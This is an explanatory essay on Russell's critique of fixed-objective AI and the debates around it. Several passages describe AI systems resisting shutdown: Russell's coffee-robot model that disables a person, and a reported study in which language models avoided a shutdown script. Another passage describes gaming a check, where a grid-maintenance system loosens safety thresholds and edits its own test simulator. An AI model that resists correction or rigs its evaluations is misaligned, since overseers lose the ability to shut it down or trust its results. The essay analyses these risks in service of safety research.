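# The critique of AI's fixed-objective "standard model" in textbooks and popular books

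## The standard model of AI and who questioned it

The "standard model" of artificial intelligence is Stuart Russell's name for the usual way of building AI systems, in which people supply an objective and the machine works out how best to achieve it. Russell is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the field's best-known textbook. He thinks this approach is a mistake because people rarely manage to write down everything they want, and that it becomes more dangerous as machines become more capable. He made that case to general readers in *Human Compatible* (2019). A year later, Russell and Norvig (2020) changed the definition of an AI system in the fourth edition of their textbook, *Artificial Intelligence*, to accommodate this critique. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had stated the core of the worry in 1960, and members of a small nonprofit and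 an internet forum had been arguing versions of it for about a decade before *Human Compatible* came out.

### Agents, objectives and utility

In AI, an agent is anything that perceives and acts. Russell (2022) includes people, robots, companies and thermostats in *If We Succeed*, an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. AI researchers design the part of the agent that turns a stream of perceptions into a stream of actions. An objective is the standard that ranks the results of those actions as better or worse. It can be a simple goal, such as arriving at the airport, or a function that gives every outcome a number.

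Russell's smallest example of intelligence is the gut bacterium *E. coli*. When it senses that glucose is increasing, it swims straight for longer and tumbles less, and when glucose is falling it does the reverse. This counts as a very modest degree of intelligence in Russell's sense because the bacterium responds to what it perceives in a way that tends to bring it more glucose. Under this definition, reasoning, planning and memory matter only so far as they help an agent act successfully, and consciousness is irrelevant.

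Philosophers described reasoning as a search for the means to a fixed end long before computers existed. Aristotle observed that a doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal, only about how. But he did not account for uncertainty. Someone with a 2:15 flight and a 45-minute drive can leave at 11:30 and probably catch it, or leave the day before and almost certainly catch it, but spend a night in the departure lounge. Choosing between these plans means considering both how likely each result is and how good it would be.

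Seventeenth-century mathematicians compared bets by their expected value in money, the payoff times its probability. By this rule, a 5 percent chance of $100, worth $5, is better than a 20 percent chance of $10, worth $2. The rule fails for large sums. A 1 percent chance of $1,000,000,100 is worth, on average, one dollar more than a guaranteed $10,000,000, but hardly anyone would take it. In the eighteenth century, Daniel Bernoulli explained this by proposing that people weigh outcomes by utility, an internal measure of how much good something does them, which rises more slowly than money does. When Russell asked his graduate students what chance of a billion dollars would tempt them away from a sure ten million, they said around 50 percent. This implies that ten million has about half the utility of a billion for them, if winning nothing counts as zero. Nobody can observe utility directly,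 so it has to be inferred from choices like this one.

The expected utility of an action *a* is the average utility of its possible outcomes *s*, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | *a*) × U(*s*)

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that this formula applies to far more than gambling. They showed that any agent whose preferences obey a few rules chooses as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function. One rule is transitivity: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. Another is that, between two lotteries over the same two prizes, the agent takes the one with the better chance of the prize it prefers. The agent need not calculate anything. Blinking before a finger reaches the eye, for example, is rational but automatic. Russell therefore calls expected-utility maximization an external description of a rational agent.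 He also grants that real people break the rules in systematic ways.

### One structure in three forms

When AI took shape as a field in the 1940s and 1950s, some early work tried to imitate human thinking, but the field settled on rationality as its notion of intelligence. In Russell's formulation, humans are intelligent to the extent that their actions are likely to achieve their objectives, and machines are intelligent to the extent that their actions are likely to achieve the machines' own objectives. But a machine has no objectives until someone provides them, so, in his words, "we build optimizing machines, we feed objectives into them, and off they go." This approach of giving a machine a fully specified objective to optimize is the standard model.

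The objective goes by different names in different branches of the field.

| System | The objective | What the machine chooses | Who supplies the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route planner | Lowest total cost of a path that reaches the goal | A sequence of roads | The programmer writes the cost; the driver enters the destination |
| Reinforcement learner | Highest expected sum of discounted rewards | A policy, meaning a rule for acting in each situation | The engineer writes the reward function |
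| Classifier | Lowest expected loss over its predictions | A rule that assigns labels | The engineer picks the loss; people who label the examples supply the right answers |

Suppose a driver can choose between a highway that takes 40 minutes and costs $8 in tolls and a back road that takes 55 minutes and is free. A planner returns the highway if its cost function counts minutes and the back road if it counts dollars. The search procedure is the same in both cases, and it uses no information about whether the driver is short of time or money.

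A reinforcement learner acts in a world where actions have uncertain results. It receives a number called a reward after each step and, by trial and error, gradually settles on the policy that earns the most reward. A discount factor shrinks later rewards. At 0.9 per step, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now counts as 7.29. Adding up rewards this way builds in an assumption about preferences, which Russell traces to a condition called stationarity. If two futures start with the same event and you prefer the first future, you must still prefer it once that event has happened. Russell points out that rationality does not require this, and that it rules out people changing their minds about what they value.

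A spam filter is a classifier that estimates the probability *p* that a message is junk. If its designers assign a loss of 1 to every error, the filter should discard any message with *p* above one half. If they instead decide that losing a genuine letter is ten times worse than letting an advertisement through, discarding a message has an expected loss of 10 × (1 − *p*) and keeping it has an expected loss of *p*, so the filter should discard a message only when *p* exceeds 10/11, or about 91 percent. The filter's estimates stay the same, but the threshold rises because the designers changed their judgment of how bad each error is.

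In these designs, a system learns how to achieve an objective that its engineers have set. A reinforcement learner improves its policy and a classifier improves its predictions, but neither changes its reward or loss function.

Other fields also optimize fixed objectives. Control theorists, who design the systems that steer jumbo jets and regulate insulin pumps, minimize a cost function that measures deviation from desired behavior. Economists design policies to maximize the utility of individuals or the welfare of groups. Researchers in operations research, who work on logistics and manufacturing, maximize an expected sum of rewards, and statisticians minimize expected loss. Anyone who objects to the standard model is therefore objecting to an assumption used in much of applied mathematics, which is a reason to examine the objection closely and to ask why the assumption has served so well.

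### Why it was a sensible choice

The rules of chess define winning, so a programmer doesn't have to infer the players' private preferences, and the program can only make legal moves. The same is true of Go, which has about 10^170 positions, so all the difficulty lies in finding good moves. Shortest-path problems are similar because road lengths can be measured. For problems like these, separating the objective from the method is very useful, because researchers can improve a search algorithm once and reuse it on any problem that can be expressed as a quantity to minimize. This approach produced Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Ke Jie in 2017.

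Russell does not dispute any of this. He treats the standard model as an extreme special case of his proposed replacement, one that applies when people can specify the relevant objectives completely and correctly "within the machine's scope of action." The limit on scope is important because it allows for omissions that have little effect. For example, a route planner's cost function leaves out the peace and quiet of the village on the back road, but this hardly matters for one driver on one evening. His contrasting example is a system that recommends medical treatments. Patients, families, doctors, insurers, hospitals and taxpayers all have preferences that bear on the recommendation, and nobody knows those preferences at the start of a case.

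### Fixed, wrong and certain

Discussions of the standard model often fail to distinguish between a fixed objective, a wrong objective and a machine's certainty that its objective is right, though these can occur separately.

A *fixed* objective is one that the machine treats as complete and certain while it runs, so nothing it observes counts as evidence about whether the objective is correct. People can still change a fixed objective. A driver can enter a new destination every morning, and an engineer can rewrite a reward function overnight, but the machine then optimizes the new objective just as it did the old one.

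An objective is wrong if it ranks outcomes differently from the way the people concerned would rank them. A fixed objective can be right, as in chess. A slightly wrong objective can also do no damage if the machine is weak or can affect little. The definition of the standard model does not settle how slight errors become serious ones, which is a question for the argument against fixed objectives.

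A program that was certain its objective was right would have a belief about what people want, and most programs have no such belief. A chess program doesn't represent its users' wishes, so it can't be confident or doubtful about them. It acts on its objective function because its code contains nothing else to act on. Conversely, a machine that starts out uncertain about what people want can still end up with what is effectively a fixed objective if no further evidence can reach it.

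Suppose a machine must choose between a treatment that prolongs life and one that preserves comfort. It assigns a 60 percent probability to the patient preferring longer life and 40 percent to the patient preferring comfort. The preferred treatment is worth 10 to the patient and the other is worth 0, so the life-prolonging treatment is worth 6 on average and the comfortable one 4. If the machine can't find out more, it can replace its uncertainty with these averages without losing anything. It then chooses the life-prolonging treatment, just as a machine with a single definite objective would. Now suppose it can ask the patient, but the delay reduces the treatment's value by 1. Asking leads to the right treatment either way, for a value of 10 − 1 = 9, which is better than 6. A machine that had already replaced its uncertainty with averages would have no reason to ask, because the answer could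 not change the value it assigns to either treatment.

Russell's general result is that one can average away uncertainty about objectives only when the machine cannot acquire more evidence about them. He therefore considers the main difference between the standard model and his alternative to be whether the machine receives information about preferences from people while it is running, rather than whether it is merely uncertain about those preferences.

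### The people and institutions

*Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (AIMA) first appeared in 1995 and has gone through four editions. By 2023 more than 1,500 universities had adopted it, so a change in how it defines AI reaches far more students than a research paper would. The first edition already ended with a section called "What If We Do Succeed?", which by Russell's account reached no firm conclusions.

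Russell was born in Portsmouth, England, in 1962. He studied physics at Oxford and earned his doctorate at Stanford before joining the faculty at Berkeley, where he founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2016. His co-author Peter Norvig headed the computational sciences division at NASA's Ames Research Center, later ran web search and then research at Google, and is now a fellow at Stanford's institute for human-centered AI. Russell wrote *Human Compatible* alone, and Norvig may not agree with every claim in it.

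Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher, coined the term "Friendly AI" for advanced AI designed from the start to benefit people. In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, at first to speed up AI development. He came to fear that superintelligent machines would be dangerous, and from 2005 the institute worked mainly on that danger. In 2013 the institute, a nonprofit now based in Berkeley, renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

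LessWrong is a discussion site about human reasoning and AI. Yudkowsky launched it in 2009 with essays he had written for Overcoming Bias, an earlier blog whose other main author was the economist Robin Hanson. MIRI and LessWrong share a founder and many readers, but anyone can register and post on LessWrong, so a post there is not a statement by MIRI.

The main publications, in order:

- **1960:** Norbert Wiener, "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation."
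- **1995:** Russell and Norvig, first edition of AIMA.
- **1998:** Russell, "Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments," an early paper on inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring what an agent values from how it behaves.
- **2008:** Yudkowsky, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk."
- **2009:** Russell and Norvig, third edition of AIMA (Russell himself dates it to 2010).
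- **2011:** Yudkowsky, "Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI."
- **2014:** Russell, with the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, an article on superintelligent AI in the *Huffington Post* (April); the philosopher Nick Bostrom, *Superintelligence*.
- **2015:** Nate Soares, Yudkowsky and two co-authors, "Corrigibility," on machines that accept correction.
- **2016:** Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two co-authors, "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning."
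- **2017:** the same four authors, "The Off-Switch Game."
- **2019:** Russell, *Human Compatible* (reissued in 2023 with a new afterword).
- **2020:** Russell and Norvig, fourth edition of AIMA (published in April with a 2021 copyright date, which some citations use).
- **2022:** Russell, "If We Succeed."

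## The argument against fixed objectives, premise by premise

Russell's argument starts with an ordinary human failing, that people leave things out when they say what they want, and ends with machines that nobody can correct. It has four premises:

1. People cannot write down everything they care about.
2. A strong optimizer pushes whatever the objective leaves out to extreme values.
3. A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to prevent people from correcting it.
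4. Greater capability makes the neglect of omitted things and the resistance to correction worse.

Together, the premises imply that if people keep giving fixed objectives to increasingly capable machines, some machine will eventually do serious, irreversible damage. Someone who agrees that objectives have gaps and that optimizers exploit them, but doubts that machines will resist correction, can instead expect a long series of mistakes that people notice and fix. Much of the published disagreement is therefore about whether machines will resist correction.

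### People leave things out

In the Greek story, King Midas asks that everything he touches turn to gold. His wish comes true, but his food turns to gold too, and he starves. The King Midas problem is getting exactly what you asked for and finding that it isn't what you wanted. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) describe the wish as incomplete. Midas wanted gold, but he also wanted to eat, and he didn't mention that. Russell makes the same point with stories about genies, in which people who get three wishes always use the third to undo the first two.

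Designers of self-driving cars face a milder version of this problem. A car that puts safety above everything drives too slowly and brakes so often that its passengers feel sick, as Quanta Magazine (2020) reported. Dorsa Sadigh, a roboticist at Stanford, told the magazine she had often got stuck behind self-driving cars in San Francisco that had stopped to avoid something like a plastic bag blowing in the wind. Programmers can add a rule about plastic bags, but there will be something else they haven't thought of.

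*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, compares objectives with contracts to answer the objection that these engineers simply did a poor job. Companies pay lawyers a great deal to anticipate disputes, but their contracts still have gaps because describing every possible situation is too expensive or impossible. Parties also leave out terms that would cost too much to enforce. Similarly, AI engineers may leave out a reward they would like to use because they don't know how to implement it. For instance, a video site can easily count clicks but has no good way to measure whether its community is doing well.

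A better objection is that nobody has to write the list. A machine could learn the objective from examples of people's choices. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, studied objectives of both kinds. They asked how much information about people's real preferences an objective must contain before a highly capable machine can safely maximize it. Their answer is a lower bound:

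*I* ≥ (1/*p*) × *D*(*V* ‖ *v*)

Here *I* is the information in bits. *V* is the lowest acceptable result on a scale where 1 is best, and *v* is roughly the result of maximizing an objective unrelated to what people want. *D*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart *V* and *v* are when each is read as a probability, and it grows as *v* approaches zero. *p* is the best chance a capable machine has of bringing about any particular outcome. When *p* is small, any single good future the designer describes will probably be unattainable, so the designer has to supply many alternatives.

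If *V* is 0.5, *v* is 0.01 and *p* is one in a million, the bound is 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, less than a typical phone photo. The theorem alone therefore doesn't show that a safe objective is out of reach. To conclude that it is, Marklund and colleagues estimate that, for an AI system that maintains a company's software, specifying one outcome might take terabytes and the list of alternatives might contain millions or billions of outcomes.

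They also assume that when the machine learns how good one outcome is, it learns nothing about any other outcome. But human preferences about similar outcomes are related, since someone who dislikes one blackout will dislike the next. A second theorem covers a machine that generalizes perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not at all between groups, and they leave more realistic kinds of generalization to future work.

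It is easy to defend the claim that objectives are incomplete, but much harder to show how complete they need to be. Russell told the Future of Life Institute that what people ask for is evidence of what they want, though "not ground truth."

### What happens to whatever is left out

In a November 2014 comment on the website Edge.org, Russell argued that when a system optimizes a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only some of them, it will often set the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those other variables, they may find the result very bad. This can happen without any hostility on the machine's part, because using up something its objective leaves out doesn't count against it.

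Imagine a care home whose staff have 100 hours to divide between medical checks (*a*) and talking with residents (*b*). Both have diminishing returns, so let the true value be √*a* + √*b*. The machine that writes the schedule starts from an even split, but its objective counts only *a*.

| Hours moved | Checks (*a*) | Conversation (*b*) | Machine's score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 14.14 |
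| 10 | 60 | 40 | 60 | 14.07 |
| 40 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 12.65 |
| 50 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10.00 |

A weak optimizer that can move only 10 hours does almost no harm, lowering total value by 0.07. An unlimited one removes conversation altogether and leaves a total value of 10. The last 10 hours it moves lower the value by 2.65, about 37 times as much as the first 10. Testing the weak version would therefore give little warning about the strong one.

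A good start can be even more misleading. If the home begins with 10 hours of checks and 90 of conversation, the true value is 12.65, and the machine's first 40 moves raise it to 14.14. The next 40 bring it back to 12.65, and the last 10 take it down to 10. Pursuing the same objective throughout raises the true value until checks take up half the hours, then lowers it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version of this. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world, the objective includes only some of them, and all of them draw on limited resources. If the machine's optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum in that state. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly, spend the freed resources on an included attribute, and score higher, so the optimization would not have settled.

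Their next theorem gives two conditions under which the loss has no limit. First, moving the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or worse than whatever minimum people set, which is typical when each good has diminishing returns. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very low. The care home doesn't meet the second condition, because conversation can't drop below zero hours, so its losses stop at 10. The mathematics supports Russell's claim about extremes fairly broadly, but it only implies disaster when an omitted attribute can fall very low.

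They also simulate a recommendation system whose designers care about four things: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. When the objective counts only revenue and engagement, the total value rises, levels off and then falls. If the objective counts any two of the four, the total value eventually drops below its starting point.

This argument depends on the attributes competing with each other, which they don't always do. A farm that maximizes its harvest also needs healthy soil, so an objective that mentions only the harvest will protect the soil to some extent. One reply is that this holds only over a limited range, because fertilizer can replace healthy soil for a while and a powerful optimizer is good at finding ways to raise the harvest without protecting the soil. That is plausible but not proven, so Russell is right to qualify his claim with "often".

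Another suggestion is to have the machine leave alone anything its objective doesn't mention. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that in their model, if every omitted attribute stays at its starting level, any gain on a suitably chosen objective is a real gain. But this requires a machine that avoids disturbing a large and unknown set of things. In the care home, the rule would also forbid any change from the even split, because every extra hour of checks means an hour less conversation.

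### The coffee robot and its off switch

A bad schedule in a care home is easy to fix if someone can change the objective, but Russell argues that a capable machine would have a reason to stop them. His usual example is a robot that fetches coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if it's switched off, so staying on becomes an instrumental goal, one it pursues because it helps with the goal it was given.

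Russell defended this publicly in October 2019. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador had just published an article in *Scientific American* arguing that intelligence doesn't by itself create a drive to dominate. LeCun posted it on Facebook, where Russell, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and several others debated it. Ben Pace copied the thread to a discussion forum as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, and The Next Web had covered the debate by October 10 in *Why Facebook's AI guru isn't scared of killer robots* (2019).

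Russell made his case with a simple Markov decision process, a model in which an agent moves between states and collects rewards. A robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person nearby has some small chance of switching it off, and the robot has a button that disables the person. If the reward is 1 and the chance of a switch-off is *p*, the robot's expected reward is 1 − *p* if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it presses the button. Pressing is therefore better for any *p* above zero, even though nobody has programmed the robot with fear, ambition or a survival instinct.

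Zador questioned whether pressing the button is optimal. He argued that attacking people is risky because they retaliate, and that an all-powerful robot would have countless milder options, such as putting a force field around its off switch. Russell replied that pressing the button is optimal in the process as he defined it, and that he also wants to avoid a robot that nobody can switch off.

However, Zador's point about risk changes the calculation. Suppose the attack fails with probability *q* and the robot loses the coffee when it does. Attacking is then worth 1 − *q*, which is better than leaving the person alone only if *q* is smaller than *p*. The robot should therefore attack only if it is sufficiently competent. This limits the argument to highly capable machines, which are the ones Russell is worried about.

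LeCun's main answer was that no sensible engineer would leave out safeguards, just as nobody builds cars without brakes. In the toy model, a penalty for harming the person solves the problem if it is larger than *p*. But it does not rule out Zador's force field, which harms no one. A designer who wants to block every way of avoiding shutdown has to list them all, and that list will have gaps for the same reasons as any other list.

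A designer could reward the robot for shutting down whenever someone asks. The robot would then obey any request that reaches it, but if the coffee is worth more than the reward for obeying, it can still have a reason to prevent requests, for example by locking the door. If the reward is worth more than the coffee, the robot may gain by provoking a request. The designer has to balance the reward against the value of the coffee, or find an objective that makes the robot indifferent to whether anyone asks.

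### What depends on a long horizon

LeCun also correctly pointed out that once the robot has delivered the coffee, its reason for self-preservation disappears and anyone can turn it off. Such a short errand gives the robot a reason to prevent an interruption in the next few minutes, but not to accumulate money, copy itself to other computers or guard against being switched off next month.

Those behaviors require an objective that continues to yield rewards far into the future and a machine that plans for them. Suppose a machine receives a reward of 1 at every step while it is running, or a single reward of 10 if it shuts down. With a discount factor γ, running forever is worth 1/(1 − γ), so the better choice depends on how much weight the machine gives to future rewards. At γ = 0.8, running is worth 5, so the machine does better to shut down. At 0.9 the two options are equal, and at 0.99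 running is worth 100, ten times as much as shutting down.

At the other extreme, a spam filter that scores one message at a time gains nothing by blocking a correction, because nothing after its current decision counts toward its objective. When Russell asked in the thread what would happen if people kept the standard model and improved the machines, LeCun replied that essentially no AI system in 2019 was autonomous. Engineers trained the systems in advance, and the systems then ran without using the objective. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their own theory. Systems that engineers train and then freeze aren't explicitly optimizing anything when people use them, although they may behave as if they were. Whether that describes language models is a separate dispute.

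In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) discusses a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár that has a similar restriction. The theorem applies to a machine in a situation unlike any in its training. For any reward function that makes shutting down the best choice there, shutting down stops being best if we swap the reward for being off with the reward for some state that the machine can keep returning to. This holds provided later rewards count for nearly as much as immediate ones.

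Krakovna and Kramár infer that machines will probably avoid shutdown in such situations by assuming that training is equally likely to produce any reward function consistent with that training. Thorstad finds this assumption implausible because modern systems generalize. A system that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never seen one.

### Would a machine ignore a warning?

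Thorstad's deeper objection is that staying switched on may help with one of a machine's goals without helping with its goals as a whole, since these might include respect for what people want. His dog, for example, would like to eat the disgusting thing it has found on a walk, but drops it when he asks. A request to shut down is also a warning that something may be about to go badly wrong, and a catastrophe would interfere with many goals. Concluding that a machine would resist shutdown even then requires assumptions about its goals and how it weighs them, and Thorstad thinks nobody has defended these assumptions adequately.

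This is a strong objection to the claim that advanced machines in general will resist being switched off, but a weaker one to Russell's claim, which is about machines with fixed objectives. Such a machine can learn facts from a warning. If someone shouts that the bridge ahead is out, a delivery robot will stop, because falling into the river would ruin the delivery. But it can't learn from the shout that its objective is missing something. If the bridge is sound but the robot will frighten a horse, and its objective doesn't mention horses, the warning gives it no reason to stop. Thorstad observes that assistance games, the framework Russell favors, let a machine treat a shutdown request as information about likely harm. To that extent he and Russell agree about what a safe machine would do, though they disagree about how likely dangerous machines are.

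The experimental evidence is thin. Thorstad describes a 2026 study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of math problems, then told them partway through that asking for the next one would run a script to shut them down. The three most capable models in the study, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown 88 to 95 percent of the time. When the researchers added an instruction to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. When they told Grok 4 that this instruction took priority over all others, its rate fell to 2 percent.

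Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated the behavior in three leading models by explaining to them how to comply or why the shutdown was happening. The original result resembles the coffee robot example because the models had a task to finish and a shutdown would have prevented them from finishing it. But the experiment involved one harmless task, and the models' confusion about which instruction mattered more explains much of the result.

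Even a machine that resists shutdown need not be a threat to humanity. A robot might resist correction by locking the kitchen door until it has made the coffee, without seeking power beyond that. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) distinguishes the claim that machines will try to put themselves in a better position to achieve their goals from the claim that they will seek enough power to permanently disempower people. Mathematical results about power-seeking mostly support the first claim, and getting from it to the second requires knowing what the machines' goals are.

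### More capable machines

The examples so far suggest why capability matters. A stronger scheduler removes more conversation, and a more competent coffee robot is more likely to win a struggle over its off switch. Marklund and colleagues describe a larger case, an AI system that maintains the software for an energy grid. The grid runs as it does today if the system does nothing, and a system that acts at random probably won't get a single change accepted.

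But suppose the system is extremely capable and its objective rewards few outages and good results on simulated safety tests. Most outages on this grid are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the system loosens the thresholds. It might then fail the safety tests, so it also modifies the simulator. Its score is now excellent and the grid is at risk of a catastrophic blackout. Engineers could have ruled out either trick if they had thought of it, but there are too many possible tricks to rule out in advance.

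The same work also qualifies the premise about capability. Under a mild condition, Marklund and colleagues prove that even an objective with very little information about what people want can do some good if engineers restrict how hard the machine optimizes it. They call this Goldilocks' law. Engineers already apply such restrictions when they keep a language model close to its original version during further training, or stop training early. More capability helps at first and harms later, much as the care home improved for 40 moves before it got worse. People who stay on the safe side give up whatever a more capable machine could have done for them.

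Capability might also make machines safer. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has objected that a truly intelligent machine would understand what people meant. But understanding a wish doesn't by itself make it part of the machine's objective. LeCun argued that a machine specialized in stopping a rogue AI would beat it, given similar computing power, because specialists always beat generalists. He also suggested that machines could set objectives for other machines, and compared this to generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces images and another judges them.

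Bengio replied that such judges tend to be biased, and that training the image generator against a judge that never changes doesn't work. The generator ends up producing the same kind of image over and over. The unchanging judge becomes one more fixed objective for a strong optimizer to exploit. A guardian machine can therefore have the same flaw as the machine it guards against, but this doesn't refute LeCun's idea, since engineers can keep updating the judge.

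The argument about resisting correction depends on how capable the machine is. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds "an element of truth" in the claim that power is useful for almost any goal, but doubts that it predicts much, because often one can't tell which of a machine's options would give it more power without already knowing its goals. The claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. That fits the premise, but it also means that the prediction is most reliable for machines far more powerful than the ones people can study safely.

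### Reset and try again

The simplest reply to the whole argument is that people don't have to get the objective right the first time, because they can try one, see what goes wrong and change it. Russell accepts this for a program in a laboratory or on a simulated chessboard. But he argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that the standard model becomes unworkable when systems move from such settings into the real world.

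LeCun thought that the real world allows resets too. He wrote that Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Societies do the same when they amend their laws. He hoped everyone agreed, among other things, that nobody can predict all the effects of a fixed set of incentives, and that people must therefore be able to update objectives when bad effects appear. He suggested that the remaining disagreement was about the risk of accidentally building a system powerful enough to threaten humanity with an objective that nobody could modify.

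Russell said that the Facebook story proved his point. LeCun had claimed that only very stupid people would put the wrong objective into a super-powerful machine, but Facebook had done so with a system that reached billions of people for hours every day. In his view, it was fortunate that Facebook could reset the objective, but the replacement was presumably another fixed objective, inside a corporation whose own fixed objective was profit. He cited fossil fuel companies as a case where resetting had failed. They foresaw global warming decades ago and, in his account, outmaneuvered everyone who tried to stop them, though nobody had designed them to threaten humanity.

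Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell worked out when resetting a machine's objective succeeds in their model. A person watches the machine and, at regular intervals, gives it a new objective or turns it off. If the machine might waste resources without limit, the only safe choice is to turn it off immediately. If it doesn't waste anything, the person can guarantee steady improvement by having it work on whatever they currently care about most, as long as it doesn't change the world faster than they can react or interfere with their ability to change its objective.

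The care home example shows why the machine's speed matters. The home again starts with 10 hours of checks and 90 of conversation. A manager who looks in after every 10 hours moved from conversation to checks will stop the machine at the even split, where the true value is 14.14. If the machine moves 80 hours before she looks, the value will have risen and then fallen back to its starting level of 12.65. If it moves all 90, nobody will be talking to the residents by the time she looks.

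A change in hours can be reversed, but resetting an objective doesn't restore an extinct species or bring back someone who died in a blackout. The method is therefore safe only if no irreversible harm can happen between two checks. It also depends on people noticing that something is wrong. Russell warned in the exchange with LeCun that a reinforcement learner with a fixed objective will learn to manipulate the people it deals with so that it scores higher. If their preferences shift to suit the machine, they may see nothing to correct.

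In his last comment in the thread, Bengio wrote that when individuals had little power, a mismatch between their interests and everyone else's did limited, local damage. As tools and organizations become more powerful, they can exploit such mismatches more easily, the damage grows, and people have less warning. Earlier, LeCun had argued that engineers would include safeguards and a way to change the objective, just as they build brakes into cars. Brakes work because a car has no reason to disable them, but the dispute is about whether a machine that plans ahead with a fixed objective would have a reason to disable its safeguards.

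## How the argument travelled from forums and MIRI to Stuart Russell

None of the four premises was new when Russell and LeCun argued about them in 2019. Norbert Wiener had warned about badly chosen objectives in 1960, and by 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro had published most of the rest. Russell began making the case in public only in 2013 and 2014. He may have taken the argument from MIRI and the people around it. Or, closer to how he tells the story, it may have grown out of older warnings and research he had been doing since 1998. Documents from the time establish some of the steps, but others depend on people's memories.

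### Turing, Wiener and Good

In 1951 Alan Turing predicted that once machines could think, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers," and said that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. Russell quotes the prediction in his slides for *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence*. In a BBC radio lecture the same year, which Russell quotes in his slides for *Provably Beneficial AI* (2017), Turing suggested that people might keep machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. Turing was worried about the machines' ability and did not discuss their objectives. His worry applies just as well to a machine with a perfect objective.

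In his 1960 article, Wiener told readers to make sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire." He was describing a case where people can't interfere effectively once the machine has started, because it finishes before they can see what is going wrong and step in. His warning covers a wrong objective and the lack of any chance to correct it, but not a machine that acts to prevent the correction.

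I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines. He called the result an "intelligence explosion." He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, as long as it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control," but he didn't explain why it might not be docile.

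### What Yudkowsky, Omohundro and Bostrom added

Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) treated a machine's goals as an engineering problem that people had to solve before the machine became powerful. He proposed that the machine should regard its goals as approximations and its programmers' statements as evidence about the goals they had meant to give it. Russell later based his alternative to the standard model on a similar uncertainty about objectives.

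Between 2007 and 2009 Yudkowsky wrote a series of blog posts, now on LessWrong, about how much a description of human values would have to contain. In "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes," someone has a device that brings about any outcome they specify and uses it to get their mother out of a burning building. They ask for her to be far from the building, so a gas explosion throws her body clear of it. They could add that she must be alive, but then she might survive with terrible injuries, so they would have to keep adding conditions to cover everything else they care about. "Value Is Fragile" makes the same point about the future of civilization. If machines preserved every human value except the dislike of boredom, people might relive one excellent experience over and over.

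These posts use stories to present the first two of Russell's premises, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell later supported with theorems. Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk," covered the details of human values less than the posts did, but it mattered because it appeared in an Oxford University Press collection, which textbook authors could cite more comfortably than a blog.

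Omohundro supplied the premise about resisting correction. In "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), he argued that a machine that maximizes expected utility would, for almost any goal, protect itself, acquire resources and try to keep its utility function as it is. If the owner of a chess machine wants to make it care about something else, the machine can predict that it would win fewer games after the change. It has a reason to prevent the change because it judges it by its present utility function, which counts only chess. Omohundro concluded that even a chess robot would resist being switched off unless its designers took special precautions.

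Nick Bostrom had been using the example of a machine that turns the world into paper clips since 2003. His *Superintelligence* (2014) combined the separate pieces into one long argument and answered common objections. His "orthogonality thesis," that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, answers the objection that a very intelligent machine would see that its goal was foolish. He also argued that testing a machine before trusting it might not work, because a machine with bad goals might cooperate while it was weak and stop once it was strong. He cited Yudkowsky often, so readers who had never visited LessWrong met many of its ideas in his book.

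### The textbook in 1995 and 2009

The section "What If We Do Succeed?" at the end of AIMA's first edition contained little of this argument. Russell's slides for *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence* reproduce two passages that appear to come from it, and neither is about machines with badly chosen objectives. One compares AI researchers to the literary theorists in a David Lodge novel, who are thrown into confusion when someone asks what would follow if they were right. The other mentions futurists who had suggested that humanity's survival may matter less once humans have created something more intelligent.

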